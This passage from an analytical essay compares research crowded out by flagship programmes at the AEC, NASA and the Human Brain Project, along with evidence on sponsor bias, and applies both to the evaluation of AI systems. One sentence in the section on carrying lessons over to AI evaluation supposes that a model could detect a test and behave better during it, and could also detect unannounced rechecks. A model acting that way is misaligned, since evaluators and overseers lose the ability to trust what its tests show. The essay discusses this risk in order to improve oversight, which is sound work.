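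In June 1971 the AEC issued interim rules for emergency cooling that were stricter than the old ones, but every plant then running or awaiting a licence could meet them. That month, according to Primack and von Hippel, the AEC cancelled experiments at Oak Ridge in which fuel rods had swelled and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the new limit. Swollen rods can block the flow of water between them. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research at the laboratory, wrote to the AEC that "no one really knows" what would happen in a core that lost its coolant. *History of the Engineering Technology Division* (Greenstreet, 1992), Oak Ridge's own account, lists the fuel-rod work as "completed" in 1971 and mentions no cancellation. Cottrell's letter, written at the time, is better evidence that the researchers wanted to continue.

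Opponents of nuclear power had begun to raise emergency cooling at licensing hearings for individual plants. To settle the issue for all plants together, the AEC opened national hearings in January 1972. A coalition of environmental groups took part, with technical help from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a small group based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The coalition obtained internal memos by threatening to sue under the Freedom of Information Act. In one, written weeks before the interim rules came out, Morris Rosen warned that the computer programs were too weak a basis for licensing. Rosen led the AEC branch that analysed the performance of reactor safety systems. The AEC moved Rosen to an advisory post around the time the hearings opened.

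Philip Rittenhouse, an Oak Ridge metallurgist, testified that many colleagues shared these doubts and read out 28 names. Curtis Haire, manager of the nuclear safety programme in Idaho, said Shaw's office reviewed the laboratory's reports before publication. In the reports on the failed cooling tests, the laboratory had to remove nearly all discussion of what the results meant for real plants. When a lawyer asked Shaw whether this was censorship, Shaw accepted the word and said reports should contain facts and avoid speculation. Haire later lost the job, amid denials that this was a reprisal.

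Here the AEC released the data but controlled their interpretation. A reader of the Idaho reports could learn that the water had missed the core of a small model, but would have needed considerable expertise to understand why that mattered to a utility.

The commissioners adopted somewhat stricter permanent rules in December 1973. Greenstreet reports that the rules led manufacturers to use thinner fuel rods, which cooled better and also lasted longer, so the safety research ended up making reactors cheaper to run. Before then, in May 1973, the AEC's new chair, Dixy Lee Ray, had taken safety research on ordinary reactors away from Shaw's division and put a former chair of the advisory committee in charge of it. Shaw resigned within weeks. Ray had in effect split the jobs, as Holmstrom and Milgrom propose. Congress later broke up the AEC and gave the new regulator its own research office.

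Rofer's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* (2015) recounts how Shaw's breeder plan led to a prototype at Clinch River, Tennessee, that the government never finished. Rofer, a former Los Alamos chemist, adds that the division had abandoned most other reactor designs to concentrate on the breeder. It also cut rival work on breeders. Idaho National Laboratory's *And the Idaho Boost* describes how Shaw and the AEC cancelled a reactor that Argonne National Laboratory had planned, although Congress had authorised the money.

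### NASA's 2005 realignment

In 2005 NASA was planning to finish the International Space Station, return to the Moon and eventually go to Mars. It needed a new crew capsule and a rocket to launch it, both part of a programme called Constellation, and wanted them flying by 2012 instead of 2014. NASA had no extra money for this, so it took funds from research within the same part of the agency.

Forehand explained the decision to colleagues in a memo of 28 October (Forehand, 2005, *NASA Realigns Research and Technology to Accelerate CEV/CLV*). He wrote that the needs of the two vehicles "now directly drive the content" of the research programmes, and that the focus would move from long-term needs to technology for near-term use. The sums for fiscal 2006, in millions of dollars, were as follows.

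| Source | Planned work cut | Cost of ending it | Freed for the vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on crews and life support | 344 | 101 | 243 |
| Exploration technology | 206 | 32 | 174 |
| Nuclear power and propulsion | | | 76 |
| Subtotal | | | 493 |
| Already moved in an earlier budget change | | | 292 |
| Total | | | 785 |

In the top two rows, NASA gave up $550 million of work but freed only $417 million, because it had to spend the other $133 million on closing contracts and winding down grants. That spending included a worthwhile $31 million set aside to give roughly 1,100 investigators and students a year to find other support.

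NASA ended the remaining animal research planned for shuttle flights to the station. It sharply reduced work on artificial gravity, which might protect crews on the way to Mars, and put less effort into new materials to shield them from radiation. It postponed life-support systems that recycle air and water over long periods. It also discontinued 80 technology tasks, including work on inflatable structures, robots for assembling equipment in space and electric propulsion. A few of these tasks were research into how to trust complex machines, such as a $2.9 million project on checking autonomous systems and a $3 million project on dependable spacecraft software.

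The managers argued that none of the postponed work would be needed soon. The first missions would go to the space station, and the first lunar visits would last about a week. Existing radiation shielding would be enough for such trips. They saw no sense in developing a Mars life-support system before anyone had designed a Mars mission. NASA would go only as fast as it could afford and could return to the postponed work later.

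Forehand also assured colleagues that NASA was maintaining the "necessary" funding for crew health, and listed nine areas, including radiation, medical care, behavioural health and measures to protect the body from weightlessness. But the budget table attached to the memo has separate lines for eight of those areas, and NASA cut all eight.

| Area described as maintained | Cut, fiscal 2006 ($ million) |
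|---|---|
| Protecting the body from weightlessness | 50.0 |
| Advanced life support | 48.7 |
| Radiation | 38.3 |
| Spacesuits and related systems | 18.4 |
| Monitoring and control of the cabin environment | 12.8 |
| Behavioural health | 5.6 |
| Human factors | 3.0 |
| Autonomous medical care | 1.6 |
| Total | 178.4 |

These cuts make up just over half of the $344 million. They do not contradict the memo outright, because Forehand promised only what was necessary and the table does not show each area's original budget. But NASA had defined "necessary" by the needs of short missions, and it kept only the crew-health research that the flagship required.

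Six years later, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the results in a ten-year survey, *Recapturing a Future for Space Exploration* (2011). The survey found that NASA's budget for biological and fundamental microgravity sciences had fallen by more than 90% since 2003. (Microgravity is the near-weightlessness of orbit.) NASA had cancelled nearly all the non-medical research in the programme. The committee blamed a lack of funds and the priority given to Constellation, and called the result a serious blow to the field. The only human research still running on the space station was NASA's own, in support of its missions.

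The 2005 realignment does not explain all of this fall, which is measured from 2003, two years before the memo. The last shuttle flight devoted to the life sciences had flown in 1998. The cuts also did not achieve what NASA had hoped, because the Obama administration cancelled Constellation in 2010.

### The Human Brain Project

In January 2013 the European Commission chose two research projects to support for ten years as "flagships", each with a nominal budget of €1 billion. One was on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick. The other was the Human Brain Project. Its founder, Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, hoped to build a working model of the brain on a supercomputer.

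Neuroscientists had doubts about the Human Brain Project from the beginning. They had no complete map of the connections between brain cells from which to build its brain model, and nobody had stated which hypotheses the model would test. Many joined anyway. Frégnac and Laurent (2014) say in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?* that they and others expected to work out the details collectively. Both were leading critics by the time they wrote, and Laurent had signed the protest letter, so this is one side's account.

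The project's funding structure gave its leaders unusual power. The European Commission was to provide about €430 million for the core project. Scientists had to raise most of the rest from national and regional funders, then apply to the project's management to join. Three executive directors made most of the important decisions, and two of them worked at Markram's institute. The directors could therefore shape the field by selection, like the company in Holman and Bruner's simulation, except that the researchers had to raise their own money.

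In spring 2014 the executive board announced its plans for the project's second phase. The project would keep its simulations, databases, computing systems, human brain imaging and "atlases" that catalogue the brain's parts. It would drop research on monkeys and apes, reduce laboratory experiments and dissolve the programme on cognitive neuroscience, which studies how the brain produces thought and behaviour. All 18 of that programme's lead scientists resigned, including its director. On 7 July researchers published an open letter to the European Commission, and by September more than 750 people had signed it. The signatories threatened to boycott the calls for partners, and without partners the project would lose about half its budget.

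Richard Frackowiak, one of the executive directors, defended the plan by calling the project a CERN for the brain, after Europe's shared particle-physics laboratory. On this view, the project should build tools for all neuroscientists, and others could do the experiments. Supporters pointed out that many biologists had opposed the Human Genome Project, which went on to succeed. Frégnac and Laurent replied that CERN exists to test carefully constructed hypotheses and that the genome project had a clearly defined goal, whereas a brain simulation without experiments had neither.

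The directors were also under financial pressure. Research Professional News reported that the mediators who later examined the dispute found that the project faced reduced EU funding, widening scientific aims and national agencies reluctant to become partners. Something probably had to be cut, but these pressures do not explain why it was the part of the project that could test whether a simulation was right.

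The Human Brain Project's board of directors quickly agreed to mediation, in October 2014, under Wolfgang Marquardt of the Jülich research centre in Germany, according to the project's slides for its funders (2015). Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* (2015) reports that all but two of the 27 scientists on Marquardt's committee agreed with the critics on almost every point. The committee's report criticised the concentration of power in a few leading scientists. It also proposed breaking the simulation into smaller pieces, according to Bio-IT World's *Systematic Overhaul Recommended for Human Brain Project* (2015). Grant's *Human Brain Project Reviewed* reports that a separate panel working for the European Commission also asked for changes in how the project made decisions.

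The board voted on 26 February 2015 to disband the three-person executive committee, according to Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015). Decisions passed to a governing board of 22. In Science|Business' *Europe's €1B Human Brain Project needs urgent reform, report says*, Markram called the recommendations "constructive" and said they would help the project become the CERN for the brain that its leaders wanted.

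The project also restored cognitive neuroscience to its core, about a year after the board had announced the field's removal. In May 2015 it invited outside scientists to apply for a share of the next phase, and the Human Brain Project's *Guide for Applicants* (2015) set aside €8.9 million for systems and cognitive neuroscience over two years. If the European Commission paid the €50 million a year it had planned, this was a modest share, about 9% of its contribution over that period.

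### Early signs

In all three organisations, the people who ran the flagship also controlled the budget for the research that competed with it, and this was visible before the cuts came. NASA once managed the life and physical sciences in the same office as astronomy and planetary science. After 1992 it moved them into the organisation responsible for human spaceflight, and many outside scientists concluded that NASA no longer thought the work important. Combining the two budgets lets a manager cut the research without consulting anyone whose main concern is that research, though it does not guarantee cuts.

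Managers also began to judge research by when the flagship would need it. NASA's planners asked when a mission would require each technology and deferred whatever lay beyond the first few years. They also needed to ask how long the research would take, because work that takes ten years has to start ten years before anyone needs the result. The AEC made the same mistake with LOFT, which was still years from its main tests when utilities were asking for permission to start up the kind of plants its results were meant to inform.

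Unanswered requests were a more specific warning. For years, the AEC's advisory committee repeatedly asked in writing for research on melted cores, and someone reading the letters in 1968 could have counted how many had led to an experiment. Resignations and transfers came too late to serve as a warning, because managers had already made their decisions by the time Haire lost his job or the 18 brain scientists quit.

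For AI companies, the closest equivalent to the advisory committee's letters would be a list of the research questions that safety staff or outside evaluators proposed, with the date and outcome of each. A company could easily keep such a list.

### Lost knowledge and late knowledge

Most of the reactor research was delayed rather than lost. Oak Ridge began a new series of fuel-rod experiments in July 1974 that burst about 110 single rods and several bundles. Greenstreet reports the conclusion that complete blockage of the water channels was highly improbable. Another Oak Ridge programme, on how heat leaves the fuel when a pipe breaks, ran its first test in 1975 and finished in 1982. The regulators got good answers to the questions of 1971, but roughly ten years late.

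The AEC did not have those answers when it issued the licences. In autumn 1972, with the national hearings still under way, it told its local licensing boards to set the cooling question aside and go ahead with seventeen new plants. An American Physical Society committee later spent a year reviewing the safety of light-water reactors. It found no reason for "substantial short-range concern" but called for a major continuing research effort, according to *American Physical Society Reports on Light-Water Reactor Safety* (1975) in the FAS Public Interest Report. The AEC's decision looks better in hindsight than it was at the time, because nobody at the agency could have known how the experiments would turn out.

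Rofer argues that earlier research might have led to changes in time to prevent the meltdowns at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011, both of which involved a loss of coolant. This is possible but cannot be tested. Rofer also states that the regulator that replaced the AEC has no money for safety research, but Greenstreet describes years of Oak Ridge experiments within that regulator's research programme.

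NASA probably lost more than the Human Brain Project did. When money returns, an agency can repeat an experiment more easily than it can reassemble the people who knew how to do it. By 2011, according to the National Research Council, scientists outside NASA had almost no part in what remained of the field, and there was little opportunity even for research on the ground. The Human Brain Project lost about a year of neuroscience research, which had no direct bearing on anyone's safety.

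How quickly the research recovered seems to have depended on what the objectors could withhold. Europe's neuroscientists controlled half of the project's future budget and most of the data it needed, and they won within a year. The scientists at Oak Ridge and Idaho depended on the AEC for money, and they needed about five years, a public hearing and a change of chair. The scientists NASA cut off had nothing that Constellation needed. By this reasoning, outside evaluators of AI have a strong position only if a developer needs something from them, such as their credibility or test questions that it cannot easily write itself.

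### How far the comparison goes

AI companies face different constraints from these organisations. A legislature sets a public agency's budget, so more money for the flagship usually means less for other work. Light-water safety research fell by a quarter during a spending squeeze. A developer with rising revenue has less need to make such a choice, because it can expand both the flagship and other research. Its scarce resources are more likely to be computing power and the time of a few experienced people.

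The AEC also had a near-monopoly. It owned the laboratories, paid the researchers and approved the plants, so a scientist who lost its support had few other places to go. AI researchers can move to a university, a government institute or a rival company. But the AEC's civilian reactor programme was unclassified, and its critics could use the Freedom of Information Act, cross-examine officials and appeal to members of Congress. Rosen's memo became public only because the AEC was a government body, and a similar memo inside a private company could remain secret permanently.

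Release evaluation also complicates the comparison, because testing a model before release is safety work, even when it crowds out other research, while building a breeder or a crew capsule is not. The better parallel is with LOFT after 1967, when one kind of safety research replaced another. Regulators supported that change, and it led to the most important discovery of the period, so we should be careful about assuming that research tied to a decision is worth less.

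We also know about these cases because they went badly enough for people to protest, hold hearings and write histories. A flagship that left neighbouring research alone would have attracted much less attention. The European Commission's other flagship, on graphene, came out of the same competition with the same nominal budget, and Frégnac and Laurent report that it caused little controversy. They credit its management, which gave the leaders of all its sub-projects a seat on the executive board. That fits the idea that control matters more than size, though graphene researchers may have had less to disagree about. Rofer gives the Manhattan Project as another counterexample, since it had a single overriding goal and still paid for several routes to it.

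We cannot infer from three cases picked in this way how often flagship programmes damage the research around them, or how likely this is at any particular AI company. We also cannot separate the effect of the flagship from that of a tight budget, because money was short in all three. That would require comparing what happened to the surrounding research across many programmes, chosen without knowing how they ended.

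## Experiments and statistical reviews from other sponsored fields

Thousands of published studies in medicine and nutrition name their funders, so researchers can compare sponsored studies with the rest instead of picking cases that ended badly. In forensic psychology and pollution control, researchers have also run experiments in which they changed whom an evaluator worked for, or seemed to work for, and measured how the findings changed.

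### Sponsorship and the choice of questions

Fabbri, Lai and colleagues (2018) looked for studies, in any field, of how industry money affects the subjects researchers investigate, and found 36. Their paper, *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, is a scoping review, which maps the research on a subject without combining the numbers into one estimate.

Nineteen of the 36 studies compared research topics by sponsor, and they showed that industry favours research on things it can sell. According to the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018), medical companies tend to fund research on drugs and devices, and food companies on single nutrients instead of whole diets. A food company can add a vitamin to a breakfast cereal and advertise it, but it earns nothing from finding that people eat better when they cook at home.

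Another seven studies examined internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries. These companies planned research that would support their policy positions and protect them from lawsuits, and they promoted their agendas through conferences and committees that included outsiders. In the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the review, described a research centre on indoor air that five tobacco companies paid for. Its studies of secondhand smoke skipped peer review and were used as evidence in court, while its peer-reviewed projects covered subjects such as carpet fumes and the benefits of office plants. O'Connor and Freeborn call this tactic industrial distraction.

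The last ten studies asked researchers about their own experience. Researchers with industry funding tended to move towards applied work with commercial uses. Researchers generally knew that sponsors could influence their priorities, but they disagreed about whether industry should have a say, and those who accepted its money were more likely to think it should.

Nutrition research shows how hard it is to separate the effect of money from everything else that shapes a field. Fabbri, Chartres and colleagues (2017), in *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda*, classified 213 randomised trials of ways to treat or prevent obesity through diet. Two-thirds of the trials with food-industry sponsors tested changes to specific nutrients. Only 33.1% of industry-funded trials dealt with dietary behaviour, such as how and where people eat, compared with 66.9% of the others. (Those two figures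 add up to exactly 100%, so they may really show how the behaviour trials divide between the two kinds of funder. Either way, chance would rarely produce so large a difference.)

But Fabbri, Chartres and Bero (2017), in a companion paper also titled *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda*, found no significant difference by funder among 121 cohort studies, which follow people over time without changing what they eat. The two kinds of study differed greatly regardless of who funded them. The categories in this table do not match perfectly, but the contrast is large.

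| Subject | Trials | Cohort studies |
|---|---|---|
| Specific nutrients | 44.2% | 17.4% |
| Foods or food groups | 11.3% | about 50% |
| Whole dietary patterns | 0.9% | 18.2% |

Research methods probably explain much of this gap, because it is far easier to assign people to eat less fat than to adopt a new way of eating for years. The field's preference for randomised trials may have contributed more than food companies did to the neglect of whole diets, so a critic who looked only at the trials might blame the companies too much. Researchers running the trials also paid little attention to how heavily manufacturers process food, whatever kind of funder they had.

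The cohort result is weak evidence that funding makes no difference, because only about ten of the 121 studies disclosed food-industry money. Twenty-one of the studies were about specific nutrients. A standard statistical test would have detected a difference only if at least five of these were among the ten sponsored studies, which would mean that half the sponsored studies were about nutrients, compared with about 14% of the rest.

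Experts also disagree about how settled the evidence is. Barbour, Rousseau and colleagues, who review policies against funding bias, write that research has consistently shown that industry money biases the biomedical research agenda. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* reports that some studies find that ties to companies skew academic agendas, while others find no significant skew. It adds that nearly all this work relies on case studies or on asking researchers, who may not notice what influences them. Most of the evidence suggests that industry money biases which questions researchers choose, but "consistently" seems too strong.

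A difference in topics also doesn't show whether industry money displaced other research or added to it. When researchers tried to review what food companies fund, only Coca-Cola and a cocoa research centre run by Mars had published enough detail. Over 40% of that research was about physical activity, a topic that suited Coca-Cola, whose drinks critics blame for obesity. Research on sugar would have shrunk if the scientists Coca-Cola funded would otherwise have studied it, but not necessarily if the money paid for additional exercise studies. The surveys of funded researchers suggest that some did change direction, but cannot show how much research the public lost.

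### Sponsorship and results

Medicine has much better evidence on what sponsored studies find. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a systematic review from the medical evidence organisation Cochrane that Lundh and colleagues updated in 2017, draws on 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funders. It reports each difference as a risk ratio, which is the share of sponsored studies with some feature divided by the share of other studies with that feature, so 1 means no difference.

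| Feature | Papers | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Favourable results on harms | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

If half of independent studies favour a drug, a risk ratio of 1.27 means that about 64% of sponsored ones do. (The National Academies' summary of Bero's talk mistakenly gives the difference as about 30 times instead of roughly 30%.) The estimated ratio for harms is larger, but it comes from four papers, and its confidence interval runs from far fewer favourable results to nearly three times as many. Cochrane rates the quality of the evidence as moderate on whether products work, low on conclusions and very low on harms.

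The last row compares how often studies' conclusions agreed with their results. If they agreed in 90% of independent studies, they would agree in about 75% of sponsored ones. A doctor who reads only the conclusion of a sponsored paper is therefore more likely to be misled than one who reads the results.

Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how researchers assigned patients to groups, how well they followed patients up, or whether they reported outcomes selectively. Sponsored studies were somewhat better at blinding, which means keeping people unaware of who gets which treatment. The review concludes that sponsorship leads to more favourable findings through biases that the usual quality checks miss.

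One possible explanation is the choice of question. Suppose, as an invented example, that a drug beats a placebo in 80% of honest trials and beats the best rival drug in 40%. Independent researchers run equal numbers of each kind of trial, so 60% of their results favour the drug. The manufacturer runs nine placebo trials for every trial against the rival, so 76% of its results favour the drug. The ratio of 76 to 60 is 1.27, the same ratio that Cochrane found, even though nobody in the example ran a bad trial or hid a result.

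Companies may also drop weak drugs early and pay for large trials only of promising ones, which would make part of their higher success rate genuine. Or they may leave failed trials unpublished. Bero described internal documents from a drug company that planned to publish trials only if they showed a significant benefit, and that replaced the outcome it had promised to measure with one that looked better. Readers can rarely spot this in a published paper without seeing the original plan, so Cochrane's finding of no difference in selective reporting offers limited reassurance. Because the review compares studies that different people chose to run, it cannot separate these explanations or prove that sponsorship caused the higher success rate.

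### Experts who thought they had a side

An experiment can get around this problem by giving everyone the same material and changing only whom they work for. American courts are a good setting for such an experiment. When a court considers whether a sex offender is likely to offend again, the prosecution and the defence may each hire a psychologist to assess the offender, and the two often disagree, each favouring the side that hired them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains that real cases cannot show whether working for one side changes an expert's judgement, because lawyers deliberately choose experts they expect to agree with them.

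Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, removed the lawyers' choice of expert. They paid 108 practising forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files, and deceived some into believing they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The experts then scored each offender on two standard instruments, the Psychopathy Checklist and the Static-99R. The checklist, which runs from 0 to 40, requires a good deal of judgement about a person's character, whereas the Static-99R relies mostly on facts such as age and criminal record.

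Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who believed they were working for the defence. The average gap on the Psychopathy Checklist was about three points for each of the three main cases, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial would, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in nearly a third of the pairs.

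We can also use those two figures to estimate how much experts on the same side disagree. If the differences roughly follow a bell curve, one expert would score more than six points above another about one time in six. Working for opposite sides therefore roughly doubled the chance of a large gap in the prosecution's favour. Because experts on the same side also disagreed substantially, a gap between two experts is not always evidence of bias.

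Murrie said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that the team was surprised by how easily it found the effect. The experts knew the instruments well, and most such experts believe they work objectively. The experiment shows that influence can occur without selection, but it does not rule out an effect of selection, and in real courtrooms the two probably combine.

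The effect was weaker on the Static-99R, the more structured instrument, according to Palo Alto University's *What should forensic psychologists know about PCL-R training*. But an expert with a fixed score still has to explain what it means. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a survey of 109 experts who assess sex offenders. Those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour ways of reporting a score that implied the lowest risk. Since the survey did not assign experts to a side, the difference may partly reflect which experts the defence hires. Still, it suggests that a structured test can leave room for bias in interpretation.

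### Changing how auditors find work

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered heavily polluting factories to hire outside auditors. The factories chose and paid the auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed the reports were unreliable. The price of an audit was often lower than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors cannot have taken them.

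*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system, run with the regulator. The sample was all 473 factories that qualified for an audit by a private firm in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned 240 to stay in the old system and 233 to join the new one, which had four parts.

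1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. A central fund paid every auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work. Factories in the old system reported paying about 24,000.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

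Near the end of the trial, the researchers also sent engineers to recheck a sample of factories in the old system, so they could compare the auditors' reports with the engineers' findings in both groups. The figures below cover all the pollutants and follow from the paper's statistical estimates.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
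| Readings within the limit, according to the recheck | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| False reports of compliance | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80%. Reports under the old system also contained an obvious sign that auditors had made up readings. For soot and dust from boilers, 73% of auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, compared with only 19% of the engineers' readings. Auditors apparently chose numbers that were legal but not low enough to look suspicious.

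Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more honestly in the new one. The improvement therefore cannot have come only from better auditors joining the trial. It also cannot have come simply from firms having more money, since a firm could have spent the extra income on its work in either system.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) This result is less solid than the one on honesty. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the researchers' own network, hides this difference by saying that factories cut air and water pollutants by 28%. The estimate also shrinks to between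 0.11 and 0.14 if we cap the most extreme readings, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were real.

The dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions because they were the most likely to face harsh penalties, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Honest reports changed a factory's behaviour only if the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator took its harshest measures, such as cutting off electricity, in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

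### Which part of the reform worked

Factories in the new system got all four changes at once, so the experiment does not show which of them mattered. The sample was too small to test each change separately, and separate tests might have been misleading because the changes depend on each other. If factories could still choose their auditor, a central fund would not stop them from looking for a lenient one. If auditors were assigned at random but paid too little to take measurements, they would still have to invent the numbers. Without rechecks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and do no extra work.

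In the trial, the pollution that auditors reported in the new system jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, but there was no such jump in the old system. Auditors who had recently been rechecked also reported more accurately in old-system factories, though not in new-system ones, perhaps because they had learned that rechecks could happen in the old system too. Duflo and colleagues treat both findings as suggestive because they did not randomize the timing of accuracy pay or these extra rechecks.

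In 2015 Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state. 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes and supported the trial, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that the regulator had still not introduced on-site rechecks four years later. Officials read through the audit reports themselves instead. The 80% reduction came from a package that included rechecks and accuracy pay, so we cannot assume that the cheaper version works as well. The national Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued rules that require random assignment of environmental auditors throughout India and leave their fees to later guidelines. Random assignment, which a regulator can carry out with software, appears to be the most popular part of the package.

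### What carries over to AI evaluation

A sample of waste water contains a definite amount of pollution, which a second laboratory can measure. Some AI results can be checked in a similar way. If a developer reports that a model solved 60% of a set of hacking exercises, another team with the same model and tools can run the exercises again. Such rechecks could catch invented or carelessly measured scores.

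They would be much less useful for judging what the scores mean, such as whether a model that does well on a virology test could help a novice make a virus. Paying evaluators for accuracy has the same weakness. Without a true value to compare results with, a fund could reward evaluators only for agreeing with one another, so it would also reward those who agreed because they all used the same flawed test.

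Even in Gujarat, factory operators knew when their auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls that day. A model that detects a test could similarly behave better during it, and an unannounced recheck may not help if the model detects that too.

Random assignment also needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, all filling in the same form. AI evaluators are fewer and more specialised, and it would make no sense for a group that studies viruses to test a model's hacking ability. A lottery could choose among groups with the same speciality if there were several. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where auditors need time to get to know the client, which would suit AI well. The central fund is easier to copy because it needs neither a true value nor a large pool of auditors.

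The forensic experiment may transfer to AI evaluation better than the Gujarat trial, because Murrie and colleagues did not have to know how dangerous each offender was. They only had to show that the scores depended on who seemed to be paying. Much of AI evaluation requires similar judgement, for instance when someone reads a model's reasoning and decides whether it shows an intent to deceive. A researcher could give evaluators identical records of such tests, tell half the evaluators that the developer had hired them and the other half that a regulator had, and compare their findings. If the forensic results are a guide, the findings would differ most on the judgements with the fewest rules.

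More structured tests would probably narrow that gap, but Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that evaluators would then put more effort into whatever is easy to score. When a developer hires an evaluator to test an unreleased model, there is also usually no opposing expert to challenge a biased score, as there can be in a trial.

The direction of any bias is also harder to predict than in medicine. A drug company nearly always wants its drug to look effective and safe. An AI developer wants its model to look safe enough to release, but a finding that the model is dangerously good at hacking also helps market it as capable. Cochrane's risk ratio of 1.27 therefore cannot be used to estimate the size, or even the direction, of bias in sponsored AI evaluations.

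Both experiments also fixed the question in advance. Murrie and colleagues chose the instruments, and Gujarat's audit rules listed the pollutants. Even an honest auditor in the new system measured only the listed pollutants and would have missed any others a factory released. These experiments are good evidence that an evaluator's employer can affect the answers, but they did not test agenda drift. The evidence on the choice of questions comes from comparisons like Fabbri's, which are weaker because nobody assigned the funders at random. A funder could produce stronger evidence by holding a lottery among qualified AI evaluation groups, giving the winners several years of funding with no set topic, and comparing the questions the winning and losing groups studied.

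## What AI developers' publications and safety documents show

Until someone runs such a lottery, outsiders have to infer AI developers' priorities from what the companies publish. Researchers have counted the companies' papers by topic, graded the reports released with new models, and scored safety frameworks against practice in other dangerous industries.

### Topics of published research

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had at least one author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They used an OpenAI model to classify papers by title and abstract. It classified 1,178 as safety or reliability research and sorted those into eight topics. They divided credit for each paper among its authors'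 institutions.

By this count, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies were therefore not neglecting safety as a whole, but they concentrated on testing and on alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developer intends. Research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities.

Strauss and colleagues also searched for words linked to eight areas where AI could cause harm once in use. Papers on these areas made up 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. The percentages in this table are calculated from their counts.

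| Area | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Behaviour, including flattery and persuasion | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
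| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

Medicine and misinformation account for the whole gap between companies and universities. Without them, the companies' share is 3.5% and the universities' is 3.2%. Companies published proportionally twice as much as universities on accuracy, which matters to paying customers. The keyword counts are also too high, because they include papers that build medical or financial tools without studying the risks. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the financial ones counted as safety research.

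A count like this misses work that a company does not publish as a paper, so work on a topic can continue after it disappears from the count. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, where developers report most of their release evaluations. They also note that Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and suggest that the company may be holding research back for competitive reasons.

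Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on commercial incentives and on a philosophy that prioritises unlikely but catastrophic futures. Developers may also focus on unreleased models because only they can study them, and leave released models, which anyone can test, to others. That division of labour does not explain the lack of research on how people use AI, because the companies hold the records that such research needs. Only six company papers dealt with behavioural topics such as persuasion, and none of the behavioural papers by either group covered addiction or the relationships that people form with chatbots.

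### Social impacts in release reports

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, graded the kind of document that Strauss and colleagues left out. They scored 186 reports that developers published with new models, and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders, on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. On each subject, a source scored 0 for nothing, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for results with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test.

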